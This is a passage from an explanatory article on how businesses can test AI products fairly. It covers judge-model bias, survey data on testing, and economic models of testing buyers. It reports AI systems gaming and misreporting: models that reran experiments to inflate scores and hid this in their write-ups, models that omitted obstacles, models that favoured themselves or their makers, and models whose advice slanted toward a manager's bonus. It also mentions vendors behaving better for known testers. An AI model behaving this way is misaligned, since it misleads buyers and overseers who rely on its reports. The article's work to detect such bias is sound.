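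The simplest protection is to use a judge model from a company with nothing on the shortlist. Many vendors build their products on another company's model, so two claims products from competing vendors may run on the same model, and a judge that seems independent may turn out to be the model inside the product it is judging. The buyer should ask each vendor which model it uses and require notice if that changes.

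Asking narrow questions also helps. "Does this letter quote the right excess?" leaves much less room for favoritism than "Which of these products should we buy?" Sending real claims to a second company may require customers' permission, as shadow mode can.

### A workable procedure

1. Choose accurate judges from at least two model families, none of which runs inside a product under test.
2. Hide names, randomize the order and require one template and length, as in any blind comparison. Also remove any statements the product makes about its own work, and don't tell a judge whether an output is its own or another model's.
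3. Give the judges the policy and the customer's file, so that they can check facts.
4. In a direct comparison, show each pair in both orders and count a tie if the verdict flips.
5. Have each judge work without seeing the others' verdicts, and keep every judge's scores separate so that a lopsided one stands out.
6. Send disagreements to a person, along with a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree.
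7. Have people verify a random sample of each product's work, and use it to correct the judges' scores.

Several AI judges' votes on the same claim aren't independent evidence, and neither are several people's grades. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant winner, but counting each case once did not.

The correction in the last step has to be done separately for each product. Suppose a judge model accepts every correct settlement and is taken in by wrong ones just as the insurer's reviewers were at the start, accepting 78 of every 100 claims from product A and 75 from product B. If *f* is the share of a product's wrong settlements that the judge accepts, the true success rate is

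(share accepted − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

The judge accepts 8 of A's 30 wrong settlements, so *f* is 27%, and 1 of B's 26, so *f* is 4%. Correcting each score with its own *f* gives the true rates, 70% for A and 74% for B. If the insurer used the average *f* of 16% for both products, it would get 74% for A and 70% for B, and buy the worse one. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pairing of judge and product against known answers because they found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves by marking shared mistakes as correct.

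The sample that people check can't be tiny. If they checked 200 claims from product A, about 60 would be wrong, which is enough to estimate its *f* to within about 11 points. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it is judging, no statistical correction can cut the human checking needed by more than half.

The insurer also has to repeat the check when the judge changes. In the mock store, one update to a Gemini model switched its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. If product A's score jumps in a month when neither the product nor the claims have changed, the insurer can run the new judge on the old verified sample before concluding anything about the product.

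## How many organizations test this way, and how many need to?

A buyer that never runs a proper test may still get a good product if enough other buyers test and vendors sell everyone the same thing. It is hard to say how many buyers run proper tests, because most surveys ask only whether an organization evaluates its AI, which can mean anything from a controlled trial to an informal vote.

### Hospitals

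The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's technology survey, which goes to every US hospital. Researchers led by Paige Nong analyzed the 2023 answers and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient's readmission, according to Healthcare Dive. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

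*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) added the 2024 survey answers. Respondents reported what share of their hospital's predictive models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system" for accuracy, for bias and after launch. In 2024, 51% of hospitals replied, usually through the chief information officer. The 2024 figures below come from the 1,587 responding hospitals that used predictive AI and are weighted to represent hospitals nationally.

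| Check on the hospital's own data | Any models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

Nong's 61% and 44% seem to match the 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so 82% and 74% are not an increase from them. About as many hospitals did some testing in 2024 as in 2023, but in 2024 they tested more of their models.

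Hardly any hospitals said they tested nothing. In 2024, 18% reported no accuracy tests, but most of those answered "don't know." If the chief information officer doesn't know whether anyone tested a model, testing probably had little influence on the decision to buy it.

In 2024, 46.7% of US hospitals with predictive models ran all three checks on most or all of their models, and 32.6% ran none of the checks that widely (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*).

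These numbers cover products that can hardly persuade anyone. A risk score contains no persuasive text, and the hospital can compare it with what later happened to the patient. Products that write fluent text have spread much faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from about 32% a year earlier. Among those users, 85% had at least one tool from a company other than their records vendor. The paper gives no figures on testing, so even the best-surveyed industry has no testing figures for the products most able to sway a reviewer.

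### Companies

Company surveys are smaller and their samples are less representative. *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), by the technology news site VentureBeat, surveyed 157 people that June, all at organizations with at least 100 employees. Half said that in the past 12 months their organization had launched an AI agent or feature that passed its internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw, and a quarter said this had happened more than once. Another 36% said it hadn't happened, 8% ran no tests before launch, and 6% didn't track causes closely enough to know. Only 5% fully trusted automated tests, and the most common complaint, from 29%, was that the tests matched real-world results poorly.

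According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of organizations with full trust nearly tripled in July, while the share reporting a failure stayed just under half. The added trust came mainly from organizations that had not yet had such a failure. For August, Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, gives a failure rate of 61% among organizations that test before launch. The comparable June figure is 54%, and the samples are too small to show whether the rate changed.

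These figures don't show how good the tests are. A company that launches 40 features is more likely to have one fail than a company that launches two, even if its tests are better. The question also leaves out the bad products that testing stopped. A survey of 2,527 decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company, has a similar problem. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after launch, including 81% of those with the most mature oversight. Those companies may launch more agents or notice more failures.

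Many companies test with tools made by the company whose model they are testing. In June, 17% of VentureBeat's respondents mainly used OpenAI's evaluation tools, 13% used Anthropic's and 17% had no dedicated tool. Using a vendor's tool is harmless if it only counts right answers against the buyer's own answer key. If it uses the vendor's model to grade the vendor's output, self-preference can affect the score. After launch, 23% automatically checked whether the answers were right, while 51% checked only that the system was running.

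Measuring results seems to be rarer than testing before launch. Yen's 2026 *Fortune* commentary, *Your enterprise customers don’t know how to buy AI*, describes a survey of 123 senior executives and managers. About 70% said they don't measure AI's impact at all, and many of them were guessing at the gains. Yen invests in companies that sell AI to businesses, but that seems unlikely to have inflated this number.

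McKinsey's yearly survey records people's beliefs about AI's effects, not measured results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people in May and June. Of those who use AI in their jobs, 80% said it had improved their own productivity. Only 37% of all respondents credited AI with any effect on their organization's operating earnings, about the same as a year before.

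The gap could exist because users overrate the help they get, but saved time may also go into easier days instead of more output, or the cost of AI may cancel the savings. The 37% figure is also based on opinion, since most organizations can't observe what they would have earned without AI.

### What "we evaluate" can mean

The table matches each method with the closest survey figure.

| Method | Closest figure | What it can include |
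|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison | None in these surveys | |
| Private task suite | 71% of hospitals tested all or most predictive models for accuracy on their own data (Chang and colleagues, 2024) | Tests that the vendor ran or had seen |
| Private task suite | At most 92% of companies tested before launch (VentureBeat, June 2026) | A few colleagues trying the product for a week |
| Measured outcomes | 58% of hospitals monitored all or most predictive models after launch (Chang and colleagues, 2024) | Counts of use, with no control group |
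| Measured outcomes | About 30% of senior executives and managers measured AI's impact (Yen, March 2026) | Estimates by the people using it |
| Outside evaluator | None in these surveys | |
| Cross-check | 81% of large companies used three or more model families | Different models for different jobs |

The last figure comes from *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 executives at very large companies for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI. The report describes companies choosing each model for the work it does best, such as one for coding and another for customer support, though a company with three model families could easily use one to check another's work.

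The hospital question is unusually precise, but it doesn't establish who did the evaluating. It also covers "post-implementation evaluation," which a staff poll could satisfy. If UCLA had only surveyed its physicians about its two AI scribes, it could truthfully have said that it evaluated them, but it would have missed the difference in logged writing time. A more useful survey would ask who chose the test tasks, whether the scorers knew which product they were scoring, and what the buyer compared the results with.

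### Why buyers skip testing

A test costs about the same whether the buyer has 50 users or 5,000. If writing a reference answer takes half an hour and staff time costs $60 an hour, a 200-task test costs $6,000 before anyone runs it. That is a third of the yearly license bill for a company with 50 licenses at $30 a month, and 0.3% for a company with 5,000.

Whether hospitals can share the cost of testing seems to affect how much they test more than their size does. Among hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 76% of those in a multi-hospital system tested all or most models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent ones. The difference by size was smaller, with 74% of large hospitals and 65% of small ones doing so. A system can run one test for all its members, although one person may also answer the survey for all of them.

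Buyers also lack people and time. In Yen's survey, a third of respondents named a lack of capacity to research and test new tools as their main obstacle. Respondents mentioned 69% of the tools only once, so a company often can't ask a peer how the same tool performed. Hospitals with the skills to build their own models were more likely to test models on their own data.

Hospitals that tested their predictive models more thoroughly were slower to adopt generative AI. Of the hospitals that ran one of the three checks on most of their predictive models, 61.1% already used generative AI in 2024. Of those that ran all three, 40.2% did, and another 40.2% planned to within a year. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Everson and colleagues still found that thorough testers were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than already using it. Cautious managers may both test more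 and buy later, so testing may not cause the delay.

Hospitals were also more likely to report local tests if they used models to predict inpatients' risks than if they used them for billing, which they may see as less dangerous. Yet billing was the fastest-growing use, rising from 36% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2023 to 61% in 2024. Billing models are unlikely to cause deaths, but they resemble an insurer's claims product more closely than sepsis alerts do.

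Some buyers couldn't act on a bad result, and for others the cost of switching makes a test not worth running. Suppose a test costs $30,000 and has a 20% chance of revealing that a rival product would be worth $200,000 more. If switching is free, the test is worth 0.2 × $200,000, or $40,000, on average, which is more than it costs. If switching costs $100,000, the gain falls to $100,000 and the test is worth only $20,000, which is less than it costs.

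Switching AI products is often expensive. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the past year, 47% of the companies had replaced the model inside a working application. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 45% either reworked the application because performance dropped or went back to the old model. In DataRobot's *2026 Unmet AI Needs* (2026), 39% of respondents named long-term vendor contracts as a barrier to changing tools, and 47% said the alternative cost too much. DataRobot sells an AI platform and promotes vendor neutrality, so it benefits from such complaints.

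Switching costs are a reason to test before signing. But even before signing, a product often has an internal champion, a manager who argued for it and whose reputation is tied to it. A test that exposes a bad product helps the company but embarrasses the champion. Yen writes that internal champions still determine whether a tool survives its first renewal, and advises vendors to build products that report their own time savings and quality so that champions have something concrete to show. The buyer then gets the product's own report on its work instead of a measurement.

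### Rules that require testing

Rules can require tests that managers otherwise have no reason to order. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. The term covers systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers. A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, urges agencies to test products while they compare bids.

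The requirement allows weak tests. An agency that can't inspect a model may query it and study the answers, which is roughly what a private task suite does. It may also send its test data to the vendor and accept the results, which would satisfy the rule even though the vendor would see the questions and run the test itself.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI that includes validating and monitoring safety performance, HIT Consultant (2026) reports. Hospitals that already test will find the certification easiest to get.

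### How many testing buyers are enough?

Economists have studied when a few careful customers protect everyone else. In *Bargains and Ripoffs* (1977), Steven Salop and Joseph Stiglitz model shoppers who can spend money or effort to find out which stores are cheap. The others choose a store at random. If enough shoppers are informed, an expensive store loses too many customers to survive, and even the uninformed pay the low price. With fewer informed shoppers, some expensive stores can survive by selling to the uninformed.

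The same reasoning works for quality. Suppose each sale of an AI product brings the vendor 30. A product that really does the work costs 10 per customer to supply, and one that is only persuasive costs 2. Buyers who test accept only the first kind, and buyers who don't test accept either. If a share *t* of buyers test, a vendor's profit per potential customer is

quality: 30 − 10 = 20

persuasion alone: (30 − 2) × (1 − *t*) = 28 × (1 − *t*)

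Selling a working product earns more when 28 × (1 − *t*) is below 20, meaning *t* is above 2/7, or about 29%. The other 71% of buyers then get a working product without testing anything.

Below that point, both kinds of vendor can coexist. Suppose buyers who don't test spread evenly across all vendors, while testers go only to those selling quality. The two strategies then earn the same when the share of vendors selling quality is 2.5 × *t* / (1 − *t*).

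| Buyers who test | Vendors selling quality |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 29% or more | All |

Even a few buyers who test help those who don't, but the share who test may never reach 29% by itself. If every vendor sold quality, testing would waste money. Suppose a test costs a buyer 6 and a bad product wastes the 30 the buyer paid for it. Testing is then worthwhile only while more than a fifth of vendors sell products that are persuasive but not good. The market settles where about 24% of buyers test and 80% of vendors sell quality, so one in five untested purchases is bad.

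The 29% depends on invented prices, and other assumptions move it a long way:

- **Price competition.** If competition cuts the price from 30 to 15, quality earns 5 and persuasion earns 13 per sale, so 62% of buyers must test. Vendors with thin margins have less to lose from being caught.
- **Persuasion on both sides.** If the good product also has to spend 2 on persuasion to win over buyers who don't test, the threshold rises to 36%.
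- **Costs paid up front.** Much of the cost of a good AI product goes into building it. Suppose quality costs an extra 8,000 once instead of 8 per customer. A vendor with 1,000 potential customers still needs 29% of them to test, but a vendor with 10,000 needs only 3%, because losing 286 sales wipes out the saving either way.
- **Weak tests.** If a test catches only half of the merely persuasive products, 57% of buyers must run it. If it catches fewer than 2 in 7, no number of testers is enough.

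The best reason for optimism is that large software vendors have high up-front costs, so they can't afford to lose even a small group of careful customers. The main reason for doubt is weak tests. The 71% of hospitals that test all or most predictive models for accuracy would be enough to meet the 29% threshold if at least 40% of their tests could catch a bad product. Only 41% of independent hospitals test that much, so 70% of their tests would have to be able to catch one. If only the 30% of organizations that measure AI's impact count as testers, the required share rises to 95%.

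Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later study of 38,455 hospitalizations found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they couldn't tell how often the model was wrong.

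Contract terms are a similar case. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the license agreement. That is below any plausible threshold for how many buyers must check the terms to keep sellers in line. Companies buying AI are more careful than people buying software for themselves, but a buyer shouldn't assume somebody else has checked.

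### When vendors can tell who tests

The informed minority protects other buyers only if the vendor has to sell everyone the same product. Suppose a vendor can identify a share *r* of the testing buyers in advance. It sells them the good product, sells persuasion alone to everyone else, and loses only the testers it failed to identify. Its profit per potential customer is 28 × (1 − *t*) + 20 × *r* × *t*, so selling quality to everyone earns more only if *t* is above 8 / (28 − 20*r*).

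| Testing buyers the vendor can spot | Share of buyers who must test |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Half | 44% |
| 90% | 80% |
| All | No share is enough |

If the vendor spots every tester, the testers get what they paid for and everyone else gets nothing from their effort.

Buyers who test are often easy to spot because they ask for audit rights and records of every answer, and their test tasks may not look like real work. Supplying two versions of a physical product would be expensive, but an AI vendor can vary how much computing it uses for each customer's requests. Marshall describes routers, software that sends each request to whichever model the operator chooses. Companies use routers to cut costs, but a vendor could use one to give demanding customers a better model.

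Companies have treated testers differently before. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars carried software that recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. In a similar case in AI, Meta entered a customized version of Llama 4 on Arena.

Vendors can also separate buyers without detecting which ones test. If large hospital systems and small independent hospitals buy different products, the systems' tests don't help the independents, so each group needs enough testers of its own. In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used the leading records vendor tested all or most of their predictive models for accuracy, compared with 52% of hospitals that used other vendors.

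Buyers who test a product protect other buyers best when the vendor can't easily tell the two groups apart. Making test tasks resemble real work helps here too, and the contract can state that the buyer gets the same version as other customers. Publishing the results helps more buyers, as long as the vendor hasn't given the tester a different version. If it has, a good result will persuade other companies to buy a product that differs from the one tested.

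## What can a product still influence when the tests are sound?

Even in a careful test, the buyer picks the tasks, the definition of success and the baseline beforehand, and decides what the scores mean afterwards. An AI assistant may influence these decisions if the buyer uses one to help make them, and none of the five methods prevents this by itself.

### Choosing what to measure

The mix of tasks alone can change which product wins. Suppose 60% of the insurer's claims concern one damaged item and 40% concern several. Product A settles 80% of the single-item claims correctly and 55% of the rest, while product B settles 76% and 71%. On the insurer's real mix, that gives the same overall scores as before, 70% for A and 74% for B. But if someone fills 90% of the test with single-item claims, A scores 77.5% and B 75.5%. A wins whenever single-item claims make up more than 80% of the test,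 even if the insurer hides the product names and keeps the tasks private.

The baseline matters just as much at renewal. If staff settled 78% of claims correctly last year but only 66% during a stormy spring, A's 70% looks like an improvement on the spring but a decline from the year. The definition of success can also bias the result. For example, counting the claims that close without staff help rewards a product that never flags a claim as uncertain.

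Buyers may well ask an AI assistant to draft these criteria, and that assistant may come from one of the competing vendors. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In the first, three models each received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had to write either their own name or a rival's next to every word. They answered in their own favor 87% to 98% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. GPT-4o showed no preference when the researchers reached it through its programming interface, apparently because it had no information there about which model it was. It favored itself again when they added a line telling it that it was ChatGPT, and it favored Gemini when they told it that it was Gemini.

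Matching words is very different from writing a tender, but Lehr and colleagues saw the same bias when models evaluated AI technologies, and instructions to be neutral did not change Gemini's bias. The models date from 2025, and some vendors' stated rules forbid this kind of favoritism. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) quote Anthropic's rule that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests and OpenAI's rule that its assistant must never steer users toward an agenda of its own, but they found that some AI systems still play down controversies about their makers.

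An assistant can also narrow the field without favoring its maker. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) examined which companies' services seven models used in the code they wrote. For speech recognition, more than 78% of the programs relied on Google. If an assistant writes a requirement like "must work with Google's speech service" into the tender, it excludes some rivals before anyone tests them.

The advice may also be unstable. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 1,536 chatbot answers to consumers' questions about products. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a personal preference 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so a team that asks only once can't tell whether a confident answer would change.

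The insurer can avoid most of this by writing the criteria itself. If it wants suggestions, it can ask an assistant whose maker has no product on the shortlist, and then check which products each suggested requirement would exclude.

### Reading the results

Some products can summarize their own trial, but an October 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI is a warning against relying on such summaries. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each and told them to invent a better way to train AI models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human invention's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

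Both models' write-ups overstated these results. When progress stalled, the models reran nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work. The write-ups misled mostly by omission, so a buyer could check every sentence and find few outright errors.

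Owen and Bye can't tell whether the models cheated, were confused or behaved incoherently. The task was also harder and more open-ended than settling claims. But a product that adjusts its own instructions during a trial and then reports its best score is in much the same position. The insurer should calculate the result itself from the raw records and ask for a list of every run, including discarded ones.

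People can also distort how test results are read, especially those who backed the purchase. On a 200-claim test, A typically fails 60 claims and B fails 52. If A's sponsor gets eight of A's failures excused as unfair and counted as passes, both products score 74%. Even an honest sponsor can do this by being more motivated to look for excuses for A's failures than for B's.

In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students role-played investing a company's money and then learned how the investment had done. Those who had chosen a failing investment themselves put more new money into it than those who had inherited the choice. The money was imaginary, and the experiment measured further spending, not how the students judged a test, but it suggests that the person who chose a product shouldn't interpret its scores.

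An AI assistant may add to the sponsor's bias instead of correcting it. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money now and paid off later. A document in their files showed that the chief executive's bonus depended on reaching a profit target. Across 5,757 trials, the models' advice tended to favor the bonus of the person they reported to, even when they were instructed to be objective, and they often presented it as neutral business advice. If the sponsor's own assistant drafts the renewal memo, the memo may likewise favor the sponsor's interests.

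To limit both biases, the insurer can write its decision rule before the test, such as "switch if B leads by at least 3 points on 800 claims." Someone who backed neither product can then apply the rule and judge any appeals without seeing the product names.

### When the product changes after the test

Vendors keep updating their products, so even a sound result can soon go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. By then its everyday model had gone from GPT-6 Sol to 6.1 Sol and then 6.2 Sol, as the price comparison in Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) shows.

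New settings can matter as much as a new model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its outer safety filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant of the same underlying model that refused every such request. This change was an improvement, and variants with full safeguards had refused all along. But a vendor could also make a claims product worse without changing its name.

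The insurer can rerun its test claims after each update and look at those whose result changed. Suppose an update breaks 14 of 200 claims and fixes 6, a net loss of 4 percentage points. An update that made no real difference would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so the insurer has reason to test more claims but not yet to complain. The contract can require notice of updates and a few weeks' access to the old version.

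### Rare failures and silent omissions

Outcome records contain only what somebody noticed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions, but a claims product built on the same models may not include those instructions.

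Suppose a customer's photographs won't open, and the claims product settles the claim without them and doesn't say so. The settlement letter looks complete, the customer accepts the money, and no one complains or corrects the error. The insurer can test for this by removing a needed file from 60 test claims and counting how often the product reports that it is missing.

If the product passes all 60, it may still fail occasionally. When a product has a true failure rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

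*p* = 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a test that found no failures. The limit is 5% for 60 claims and 1% for 300. At the insurer's volume, a 1% failure rate could mean ten failures a week. If checkers notice only a share *d* of failures, the limit rises to 3 / (*n* × *d*).

| Cases without a noticed failure | Checkers notice every failure | They notice half | They notice one in ten |
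|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Rare failures can still decide whether a product is worth buying. If one claim in 1,000 leads to a wrong payment of $50,000, that averages $50 a claim, which could easily exceed what the product saves. A 300-claim trial would have a 74% chance of missing the problem. AI developers look for such failures at a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior.

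The rule also depends on the clean cases resembling future ones. Testing on three hundred claims from a dry summer gives the insurer little evidence of how the product will handle flood claims.

### What remains of product A's advantage

At the start, persuasion added 8 points to A's rating and 1 to B's. Suppose 2 of A's points come from its well-known name and the vendor's visits, 2 from longer and neater letters, and 4 from explanations that make wrong settlements look right. B's point also comes from its explanations, so explanations account for 3 points of A's 7-point advantage, and the other two sources account for 2 each.

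Blind comparison removes the 2 points for the name and visits, but A still leads 76 to 75 and the insurer still picks the wrong product. Requiring the same template and length removes another 2 points, which puts B ahead 75 to 74. A keeps the last 3 points because reviewers still read the explanations. B's 1-point lead would look like a tie in any test of realistic size.

A private task suite with an answer key removes all 7 points and gives the true scores, 70 and 74. Product A could still win if the test contained too many single-item claims.

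**Measured outcomes** can bring back the whole advantage if the insurer counts the wrong thing, such as the share of settlements that staff later correct. If handlers miss the same errors as the reviewers did, they correct 22 of A's 30 wrong settlements per 100 claims and 25 of B's 26, so A appears to make fewer mistakes though it makes more. Auditing a random sample of all settlements against the files, without knowing which product made them, removes this error.

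**An outside evaluator** who never met the salespeople also removes the first 2 points. Up to 5 points remain if the evaluator scores the letters by reading them, but none remain if the evaluator uses the insurer's claims and answer key.

**A cross-check** by another vendor's model, with the names hidden, may also leave 5 points. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed choices between product descriptions. Five models chose the ones GPT-4 wrote 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models didn't detectably favor their own writing over other models', so switching vendors may not reduce this bias. The author sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recompute the analysis from public counts. Correcting the judge's scores separately for each product, as described earlier, removes most of the remaining bias.

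The table applies the same reasoning to every route of influence, assuming that the insurer runs each method as described in the earlier sections.

| Route of influence | Blind comparison | Private task suite | Measured outcomes | Outside evaluator | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and sales contact | Removed, unless reviewers recognize the product | Removed: the key ignores names | Reduced: records replace opinions, but staff know the product | Reduced: no sales contact, but may know the name | Removed if the insurer hides names |
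| Wording and layout | Reduced: a template evens out length, not confidence | Removed where answers are checkable | Reduced: convincing errors may go uncorrected | Reduced: depends on checking answers | Reduced: no self-grading, but models share tastes |
| Choice of tasks, measure and baseline | Untouched: reviewers score what they get | Reduced: random draws fix only the task mix | Reduced: live work fixes the mix, not the measure | Reduced: an outsider can choose the tests | Untouched: the judge scores what it gets |
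| Better behavior during tests | Untouched: reviewers see only trial output | Reduced by realistic tasks | Removed: the work is real | Reduced: some evaluators can study the model's workings | Reduced: the judge can also read live work |
| Rare failures and omissions | Untouched: too few cases | Reduced: the insurer can plant missing files | Reduced: many cases, but only noticed failures count | Reduced: some search for severe failures | Reduced: reads every case, but shares some errors |
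| Reading of the results | Untouched: names return before the decision | Untouched: a sponsor can excuse failures | Untouched: a sponsor can blame the rollout | Reduced: the outsider writes the report, but the buyer decides | Untouched: people interpret the verdicts |
| Updates after the test | Untouched: scores cover the old version | Reduced if the insurer reruns it | Reduced if recording continues | Untouched: the report covers one version | Reduced: the judge can keep reading new work |
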